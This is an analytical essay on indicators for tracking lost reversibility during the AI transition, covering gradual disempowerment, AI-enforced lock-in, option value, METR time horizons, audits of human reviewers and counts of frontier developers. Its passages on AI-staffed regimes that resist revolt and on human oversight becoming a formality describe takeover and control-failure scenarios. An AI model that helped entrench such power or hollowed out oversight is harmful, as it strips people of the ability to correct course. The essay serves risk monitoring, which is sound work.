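# Indicators that reversibility is shrinking during the AI transition

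## What it means for options to close

Reversibility is how feasible it is for some actor to undo an arrangement, given the cost, the time required and who would have to agree. It has become a subject in AI policy because companies and governments are handing AI systems a growing share of work, decisions and enforcement, and some of the resulting arrangements may be far harder to leave than they were to enter. Some researchers want to track this with indicators, which are quantities that can be measured repeatedly and stand in for something that can't be observed directly. The share of national income that goes to workers is an obvious candidate. Whether indicators could work depends on which options are supposed to be closing, and how.

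### Two routes to the same loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people want. The paper attributes this partly to explicit control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more to implicit control, which comes from institutions' dependence on people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and firms need workers, who then spend their wages. This dependence has kept institutions tied to human interests even under rulers who held no elections. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and their spending will no longer steer what the economy produces.

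Competition pushes firms and states to hand decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Where markets already reward something harmful, AI systems can supply it more effectively. Losing human influence in one area also weakens it in others, because companies that grow rich on automation can spend the money on lobbying. Even if every AI system does just what its operator asked, people in general can lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be effectively irreversible.

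The best historical parallel for this argument is the rentier state, which is funded more by oil or similar revenue than by taxes on its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position, and if AI systems also did its policing, there would be no human officers to refuse orders. The parallel is suggestive but hardly decisive. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens. No country has yet run without its people's labour, so the argument rests far more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

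In the other account, people want their arrangement to last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider what would become possible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AI could weaken each of the forces that have ended regimes in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and coups or revolts. A regime whose soldiers are AI systems that share its aims cannot lose them to a mutiny. AI officials need not age, the regime can store copies of them in many places, and digital error correction can preserve a record of its goals more or less indefinitely. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its agenda for millions of years.

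That is a claim about feasibility. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to try, and they are less confident that an AI system's goals would stay fixed than that its data would. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays relied on the same idea, had earlier listed it among the weakest parts of his argument in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But one can worry about a thirty-year regime without believing that a million-year one is possible. Over that shorter period, a group would be hard to dislodge if it held most of the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, released or not) and most of the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems), and no longer needed many people to enforce its decisions.

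### Reversible by whom, and back to what

How reversible an arrangement is depends on who is trying to reverse it, what reversal would cost, and how quickly it could happen. A parliament can break up a company that its customers can only complain about. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Speed matters because a remedy that takes twenty years is little use if the harm happens within two.

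Judging reversibility also means asking what state a reversal would restore. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Household budgets return to where they were, but citizens don't regain their leverage, because the government now supports them instead of the other way around. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the economic problem becomes a political one whose solution depends on a state with less reason to listen to its citizens.

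Difficulties of reversal also differ in kind:

- Some reversals are impossible. A developer that publishes the numerical weights of an AI model cannot recall the copies that strangers have downloaded.
- Some are costly. In 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, which meant altering signs, junctions and buses across the whole country for a change that took effect in one night.
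- Some are slow. The judges of the United States Supreme Court sit for life, so a majority there may take decades to turn over even if most voters dislike it.
- Some are merely unwanted. Anyone can buy a keyboard with a different layout from QWERTY, and hardly anyone does.

The persistence of an arrangement is weak evidence that anything prevents change. *What is lock-in?*, an essay surveying definitions of the term, cites QWERTY, as people often do, as a bad standard that history has stuck us with. A commenter on the essay points out that nobody has proved the layout inferior, and cites experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for market participants persisting with a worse product and found none.

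Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement persists because no one is both willing and able to change it. The same essay lists Toby Ord's three kinds of lasting dystopia, which show different ways this can happen. In the first, people dislike their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In the second, a small group enforces a world that the rest reject. In the third, people are wrong to want the world they have. This kind would be the hardest to detect from outside because people would seem content.

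Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer a definition of lock-in that doesn't refer to actors. They say a feature of the future becomes locked in when serious uncertainty about how it will turn out gives way to a much smaller set of possibilities. They distrust talk of who is "able" to change things when an institution might consist of AI systems built to dislike certain changes. That worry is fair, but they concede that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash commitment from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. A definition based on actors is more practical for monitoring, because observers can count the people who hold a veto but can't observe the range of possible long-run futures.

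Losing options for good is different from relying on AI or losing influence. *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI lock-in" to mean reliance on AI that erodes human skills, which can cause lock-in in the wider sense but need not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A society could lose meaningful influence for a decade and still recover it.

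### Entrenchment that most people welcome

The abolition of slavery is a lock-in by these definitions. In the United States it rests on a constitutional amendment ratified in 1865, and reversing it would usually require the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Almost no one with the power to reverse it is willing to. A simple measure of how hard the law is to reverse would have risen in 1865, just as it rises when a dictator writes his own powers into a constitution.

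Asking "by whom" helps somewhat. Abolition closed an option for slaveholders and opened many for about four million people who previously could not leave or bargain. But it is probably more useful to ask whether an arrangement leaves intact the means of revising it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to resist change from all but a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. *What is lock-in?* gives the example of a rule against ever banning criticism, which keeps every other rule open to challenge. The Thirteenth Amendment leaves the means of revision intact, since Americans can still argue about it, vote and amend the Constitution.

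The essay also draws a warning from this history, following the philosopher William MacAskill. If a society had permanently fixed its values while it still accepted slavery, it would have made slavery permanent too, and most of its members would have felt they were protecting something precious. Present values may contain errors as bad. So showing that reversibility has fallen doesn't settle whether to regret it, which is a separate judgement that somebody has to defend.

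### What a permanent choice costs

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible choice needs a better reason than a reversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, as Li (2026) recounts in *Metis AI*, that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently once more information arrives has a positive value, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalised the logic in 1994 by treating an irreversible commitment as the exercise of a financial option. Committing gives up the option, so the expected gain has to cover the option's value as well as the ordinary costs.

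Suppose a government can make a permanent commitment that has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 10. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so a government that only compares committing now with never committing will commit. If it can first learn which outcome would follow, it can commit only when that outcome is good. This raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus any loss from waiting. Waiting is therefore better than committing immediately if that loss is less than 4.

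The same numbers can be used to value reversibility. Suppose the government commits at once but can undo a bad outcome and return to zero at a cost of *k*. For any *k* up to 10, the commitment is then worth 6 − 0.4*k*. If undoing is free, the government gets the full 6 without waiting. If undoing costs 10, it gains nothing, and the value is back to 2. Shrinking reversibility means a rise in *k*, which lowers the value of the commitment before anything has gone wrong. The loss does not appear in the government's accounts.

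Waiting is not always the better choice. The losses from delay may exceed 4. A hospital system that holds back a good diagnostic tool for five years, for example, loses patients in each of those years. The information may also be poor. If the advance signal is right with probability *q*, whichever way things turn out, acting on it is worth 10*q* − 4. That is 4 for a signal that is right 80% of the time, but only 2, the same as committing blind, for one that is right 60% of the time. Or the opportunity may disappear during the wait. If there is a two-in-three chance that a rival takes it first, the value of waiting for perfect information falls from 6 to 2, which is again no better than committing blind.

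Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning applies where the decision-maker can choose the timing. The harder case, and the one that matters most with AI, is when waiting also closes options. A government that postpones a rule on AI in policing until the evidence is better may find that its police forces have meanwhile reorganised around the systems, making the effects of the delay permanent. In such cases, option value can't be used to decide between acting and waiting until someone estimates how much each would close off, and how fast. Indicators would supply these estimates.

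### Four premises behind monitoring

The case for monitoring rests on four assumptions: options can close gradually, the closing leaves observable traces, the traces appear early enough to act on, and someone is able to act on them. Critics have disputed each assumption.

If options closed all at once, a series of measurements would show nothing until it was too late. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a feedback loop within two to ten years. It agrees that this growth would be continuous, but adds that continuous growth can still be very steep. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the opposite objection, criticizing the gradual accounts for all assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalls, options might stop closing too. Neither objection refutes the premise, which requires only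 that some important options close over years. But they do show that monitoring offers no protection against a sudden seizure of control.

The main difficulty with traces is that decline may look like success. Kulveit and colleagues expect an economy that is slipping out of human control to show strong growth, and a state in the same condition to have less crime and better services, with elections still taking place. They also say that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Even a clear trace can be ambiguous. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* used simulations and real usage data to study whether language models feed people's beliefs back to them, and found sudden, sustained drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out. The drops fit the proposed feedback loop, but a narrower range of views at one moment isn't yet an inability to change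 them. Counts of how often people rely on AI are ambiguous too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes real conversations with language models, points out that deferring to a model is not disempowering in itself, but becomes so when, for instance, it distorts someone's picture of reality or their value judgements.

So the traces probably exist, but interpreting them takes time. The time available is the lead time, the interval between an indicator's signal and the point after which a response no longer works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems human control may shrink in steps so subtle that nobody notices before people have ceded authority, though it offers some hope of forecasting from long series of observations. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the tipping points as an open research question. Without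 at least a rough idea of where those points lie, no one can tell whether a warning is early.

The last premise, that someone can act, is perhaps the weakest, because the process being measured weakens the people who would respond. A labour movement that notices its members becoming replaceable has already lost some of its power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI's role would serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they also believe that intervention is possible now. If both are right, a warning is most useful while it is still easy to dismiss, and governments have seldom been good at acting on such warnings.

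### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would say that much of this is the wrong problem. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through society, which it argues takes decades. Factory owners got little out of electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also thought reports of rapid generative AI adoption were misleading, because 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5%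 of work hours.

On this view, ordinary correction has time to work. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI in the same piecemeal way. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, over drastic intervention, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they later added that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones, and that "normal" was never meant to imply that adapting would be trivial.

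The AI Futures Project replies that this view is based on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a prediction tool, but in one study the essay cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals had gone from 19% to 79% in a year. These numbers show that people adopt the tools quickly, but they are weaker evidence that people are giving up authority, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still decides on the treatment. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) covers much of the same ground as the essay, with another year's evidence.

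In its reply, the AI Futures Project also says that the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. Any correction would depend on these bodies or would have to be made to them. AI could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still reach the upper levels of a ministry or an army within a few years. The average rate of adoption would then be a poor guide to how much room for correction remained.

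Slowness is also a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues than it seems, since their scenario is deliberately slow. Factories took forty years to rebuild around electric motors, but the slow pace did not make the change easier to reverse. The main dispute between the two sides is whether institutions adapt faster than they erode. Some of this can be measured, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They framed some of their predictions so that events could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they ask for measures of adoption that record how intensively people use AI, whether it assists or replaces workers, and how consequential the decisions involved are.

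## What makes an indicator useful

Narayanan and Kapoor ask for better measures of AI adoption, while other researchers propose measures of power, oversight or capability. Five criteria help to compare them:

- The indicator tracks the right thing. When it changes, people have gained or lost some ability to undo an arrangement.
- It comes out regularly, and its compilers use the same method each time.
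- It moves early, while a response can still work.
- It gives few false alarms, since officials learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong.
- The people and companies it measures cannot easily distort it.

An indicator can do well on most of these criteria and still be of little use. A well-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and estimates the longest tasks each model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by how long the tasks take people. The measure tends to move early, because AI can usually do a job long before an institution lets it. But it measures what AI systems can do, and a government could in principle have very capable AI without losing any ability to change course.

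The chart is also noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart, or about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. A government with a threshold of 24 hours couldn't have known whether the model had crossed it. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little basis for an upper limit.

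METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New tasks let the test measure greater capabilities, but they can also make earlier and later scores harder to compare. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

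### Leading and lagging indicators, levels and trends

A leading indicator changes before the thing it stands for, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Suppose a tax office might no longer be able to work without its AI system. A failed attempt to switch the system off would be conclusive, but it is a lagging indicator and would come too late to prevent the dependence. The number of staff who can still assess a tax return by hand is a leading indicator, because it may fall for years beforehand. It is less certain, since the number might fall because the office has fewer returns to assess.

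The level of an indicator shows how much room is left, and the trend shows how fast that room is shrinking. Suppose a tax office needs 10 trained assessors to keep operating by hand. An office that has 40 and loses 5 a year reaches that limit in six years, while one that has 100 and loses 30 a year reaches it in three. Levels alone would wrongly suggest that the first office will reach the limit sooner.

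Measuring a trend requires at least two comparable readings, and these are often missing. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI has published monthly data on how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, while Google has published a similar chart for only one period. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports.

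### The timing condition

An indicator gives a usable warning only if

lead time > publication lag + decision time + time the response takes to work,

where lead time runs from the event that the indicator registers. Economists split up the delay in economic policy in much the same way. They call the time a government needs to notice a shock and decide what to do the inside lag, and the time before its action has an effect the outside lag.

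If an index covers a calendar year and is published at the end of the following March, an event on 31 December appears in it after 3 months, and an event on 1 January after 15. If a legislature then takes 18 months to pass a law, the law arrives 21 to 33 months after the event, not counting the time it takes to come into effect. If setting up a regulator takes another year, the total is 33 to 45 months. Any annual publication has this kind of delay, including Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth in a yearly series.

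In METR's original chart, the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, and Anthropic gave roughly the same rate in June 2026. At that rate, task length would double about 5 to 8 times in those 21 to 33 months, so AI systems could by then do tasks roughly 40 to 300 times as long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of METR's update, gives a slightly faster doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 6 to 9 doublings over the same period.

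Naam thinks such extrapolations badly overstate what happens in real work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% reliability only on research tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Progress looks faster at lower reliability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Even at one doubling every seven months, task length would double 3 to 5 times during the delay in the example.

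These doublings show how out of date a warning might be by the time anyone acts on it, but not how many options have closed. Whether 33 months is too long depends on the lead time, which nobody seems to have estimated for most of the arrangements at issue.

The condition does show where a government could save time. If the index came out quarterly, one month after each quarter ended, an event would appear in it after 1 to 4 months, and the law would follow 19 to 22 months after the event. That takes 11 months off the worst case but only 2 off the best. If the index stayed annual but the legislature had agreed its response in advance and needed only 3 months to activate it, the total would be 6 to 18 months. In this example, deciding faster helps more than publishing faster. Waiting for a second annual reading to rule out a false alarm would add a full year.

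### Numbers supplied by the companies they measure

Much of the relevant data belongs to AI companies, which decide how much of it outsiders see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His reasons are serious, but readers still have to take METR's results largely on trust.

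Wording can also mislead. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic had thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But the wording would have mattered a great deal if a rule had applied at a factor of two, and companies have stronger reasons to shade a number once something depends on it.

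Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear which number to watch. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two figures from METR's assessment. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. The company's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both figures could be accurate, since faster individual work need not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Neither measures whether Anthropic's researchers could still do their work without the model.

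### Heavy use is not lost control

Adoption figures have the same weakness. Fudan University, summarising Stanford's index, puts adoption among organisations at 88%. That figure would be the same whether all of those organisations could drop AI tomorrow or none could. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, points out that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense. Many people would call it a gain. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement.

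OpenAI's report contains both kinds of measure. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September, which shows only that use is heavy. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is closer to a measure of reversibility because it reflects how much researchers think they would lose without the agents. But the question is hypothetical, and researchers may be willing to trade so much because the agents are very good, not because their teams have forgotten how to work without them. To find out which, OpenAI would have to take the agents away from some teams for a while and see what those teams could still do.

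Researchers can also study the effects of AI use rather than the amount. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations such as those in which an assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision and the user appeared to follow it word for word. The study found that conversations with the potential to disempower users had become more common in user feedback data, but it could not determine why. It also covers only individual users, and a country's institutions could become dependent on AI without any single user having a worrying conversation.

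The essay on measuring disempowerment suggests testing officials who oversee AI decisions by sending them examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. Suppose an official approves 99% of the benefit decisions that an AI system proposes. The system may be right 99% of the time, or the official may have stopped reading. An auditor could check by slipping in 200 cases with known errors. If the official catches 180 of them, she is still exercising control, but if she catches only 12, her approval is a formality. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

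Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the official's catch rate. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, whereas 180 out of 200 narrows the range to 85% to 94%. The auditor also has to know the right answers, which gets harder as AI takes on work that people struggle to check. A commenter on the essay argues that the test works best for errors that somebody expected, and that it doesn't measure institutional reasons for failure, such as staff who fear liability or managers who respond slowly to a real problem that a reviewer has flagged. A better audit would therefore also record whether each flag changed the decision, and how long that took.

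### An index of power that nobody has built

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for measuring power in AI. It treats power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and borrows four dimensions from the political scientist Robert Dahl. A's bases are its resources, such as data or money. Its means are the ways it uses them, such as passing a law. The scope is which of B's actions A can affect, and the degree is how much A changes the probability of each. The index adds the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B.

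The proposed index would start with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Four groups give 12 one-way relations, and six dimensions for each make 72 entries. Splitting the technology sector into individual companies would add more. For reversibility, the most useful entry is probably the cost to B, the group that complies or refuses, but the paper describes it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. The difference matters because a hospital that can easily follow its AI supplier's terms but would be ruined by rejecting them is stuck, and only the cost of refusing would show that.

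Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to choose the measurements. Experts from all four groups would answer surveys anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, repeating this until the answers settled. Anonymity matters because the participants have power over one another, and a campaigner might otherwise defer to a technology executive. The panel would have to agree on the actors, the indicators, the data sources, how to handle missing data and who should publish the results.

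A standard handbook on composite indices lists ten steps for building one, and Kim and colleagues carried out the first, the theoretical framework. There appear to be no published scores as of November 2026. Similar indices measure other things. The OECD (2026) has one for national AI capabilities, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives pilot results for an index of how participatory, inclusive, transparent and accountable AI providers are. Anyone building a working index of power would still need to combine its scores carefully.

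### How an average can hide a closed option

Suppose a country scores 90 out of 100 for how easily voters can remove the government, 85 for independent courts, 80 for entry by new firms, 85 for freedom to leave, and 10 for its ability to withdraw the AI system that runs its welfare payments. The mean is 70. A year later, the first four scores have each risen by 5 and the last has fallen to 0. An index based on the mean would rise to 72 even though the country can no longer withdraw the system, while an index based on the lowest score would fall from 10 to 0.

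Missing data can hide the same problem. If the welfare ministry refuses to say whether it could withdraw its system, an index that averages the other four original scores gives 85. Counting the missing score as zero gives 68. *Measuring What Matters* reports both kinds of figure, along with how much evidence each rests on. A provider then gains less by withholding its worst result, because doing so can no longer improve every version of its score.

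The minimum is more prone to false alarms, because it picks out whichever score has the largest downward error. If five options each have a true score of 50 and each measurement has a typical random error of 10, the mean will usually be within 5 points of 50, while the minimum will average about 38. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is a compromise. The United Nations adopted one for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a high score in one area would no longer fully offset a low score in another. In the example, the geometric mean is about 55 in the first year and 0 in the second.

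Whether to use the maximum or the minimum score depends on whether the options can replace one another. If a dissatisfied customer can either sue a supplier or switch to another, one good route may be enough, so the maximum is the better guide. If a government has no staff or records to pay benefits next week without the AI system, fair elections won't fix that, so the minimum matters. The answer may also differ from person to person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses human agency as a single number from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A society could score well while a large minority had no usable options. Publishing the separate scores alongside any total would at least let readers see this.

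## The number of independent developers at the frontier

The simplest candidate indicator is the number of developers. If several companies can supply AI of roughly equal quality, a government that loses confidence in one can switch to another, and no company can dictate terms to everyone. If only one company can, a government that leaves it has to accept worse AI or none. The count depends on how close a developer's AI must be to the best system, and on what makes a developer independent of the others.

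### How close is close enough

A frontier developer is one whose best model falls within a stated distance of the best model available at the time. This distance can be measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, which combines results from many AI tests into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 7-point gap represents about six months of progress.

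On 1 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 162.5. Taking each developer's best model gives three quite different counts:

| Distance from the best score | Equivalent in time | Developers | Added at this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 3 months | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 7 points | 6 months | 6 | Google DeepMind, xAI, Moonshot AI (China), Alibaba (China) |
| 14 points | 12 months | 10 | Meta, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek (China), Z.ai (China) |

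DeepSeek and Meta missed the six-month cut-off by 0.3 points, although the 90% intervals around their scores are about 4 points wide. Loosening the cut-off by half a point, or about two weeks of progress, would raise the count from six to eight.

The right cut-off depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that wants to summarise letters can probably manage with a model a year behind the best, so it has ten developers to choose from. A cyber-defence agency facing attackers who have the newest models may have only two.

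The rankings also depend on the test. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index, also had Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but it ranked Meta third, compared with eighth on the ECI. This is probably partly because Meta had just released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48 against 53 for the two leaders, according to a post archived by The Code. Public voting makes the field look even closer. Stanford HAI found that four companies were within 25 points of each other in March on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. OpenAI, which had the highest ECI score that month, was fourth on Arena, 22 points behind Anthropic in first place. Under the Elo system, which Arena borrows from chess, that gap means voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only 53% of the time.

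All of these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer may be further ahead than they suggest.

### Counting by size

A plain count gives a developer with 1% of the market the same weight as one with 60%. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If *n* developers are the same size, *H* is 1/*n*. The effective number, 1/*H*, is therefore the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same concentration.

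Suppose four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Then *H* = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 3.3. If the two largest merge, *H* = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and the effective number falls to 1.9, while the plain count falls only from four to three. A merger adds twice the product of the two shares to *H*, which is 0.24 here. A merger of the two smallest would have added only 0.04. American competition authorities multiply *H* by 10,000 and regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this market was already well above the threshold at 3,000 and rises to 5,400 after the merger of the two largest.

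Revenue can be divided into shares, however, while capability can't, even with ECI scores, because the ECI scale has no meaningful zero. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The effective number for those eight firms therefore can't be higher than about 2.4, though this figure leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. It also understates the Chinese developers' importance to dissatisfied customers, who could switch to a free model that earns its developer almost nothing. The plain count of developers is a better guide than revenue to where people could go, though still a rough one, because revenue only shows whom they depend on now.

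### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Counting changes in the top-scoring model overstates competition between developers. In eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's September scores, one OpenAI model replaced another, and the other nine involved only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between 12 September 2024 and 1 September 2026, OpenAI held the top score for all but 123 days. If shares are measured by days in the lead, OpenAI had 83%, Anthropic 12% and Google 5%, which gives an effective number of developers of 1.4.

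That is too pessimistic, because it gives a whole day to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The lead has also moved since. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, counts 12 changes of lead between companies up to November, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 174. The leading company can therefore lose its place, but there is little sign of newcomers taking it, as only three companies have led since GPT-4 came out.

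### Open-weight models a few months behind

A country that every commercial supplier refuses to serve can still run open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, if it has suitable hardware. How much capability it would lose depends on how far these models lag behind the best commercial ones.

Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be closer to seven months than four. The two figures probably differ because the lag in months is measured from when a closed model first reached the same score, while the gap in points is measured against the best closed model at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index,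 where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was still nine points behind Claude Fable 5. A month later, according to Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the same index.

The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Developers may also have tuned their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The essay also warns that the gap may be overstated, because the outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly.

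Open-weight developers lag the frontier by four to eight months, so under a six-month cut-off they may or may not count as frontier developers, depending on the test. The lag hardly matters for most public services, but it matters much more in cyber-defence, where the measured lag is longer and an attacker might have the better model.

### Independent of what

Two developers are independent with respect to an event if it could stop one without stopping the other. The number of independent developers therefore depends on the event.

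Shared investors are a fairly weak tie between developers. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns about 14% of it, without voting rights, according to court filings reported in 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. None of these stakes lets an investor order two developers to act together, but an investor that profits from both has less reason to help one displace the other.

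Shared suppliers tie developers together more strongly than shared owners do. Anthropic trains partly on chips that Google designed, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use. A blockade of Taiwan could halt the expansion of several developers at once, even if they had no owners in common.

Acquisitions are easy to count, but some deals reduce the number of independent developers without one. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and licensed its models. Inflection continued to exist, so a register of companies would not have changed, even though one fewer team was trying to reach the frontier.

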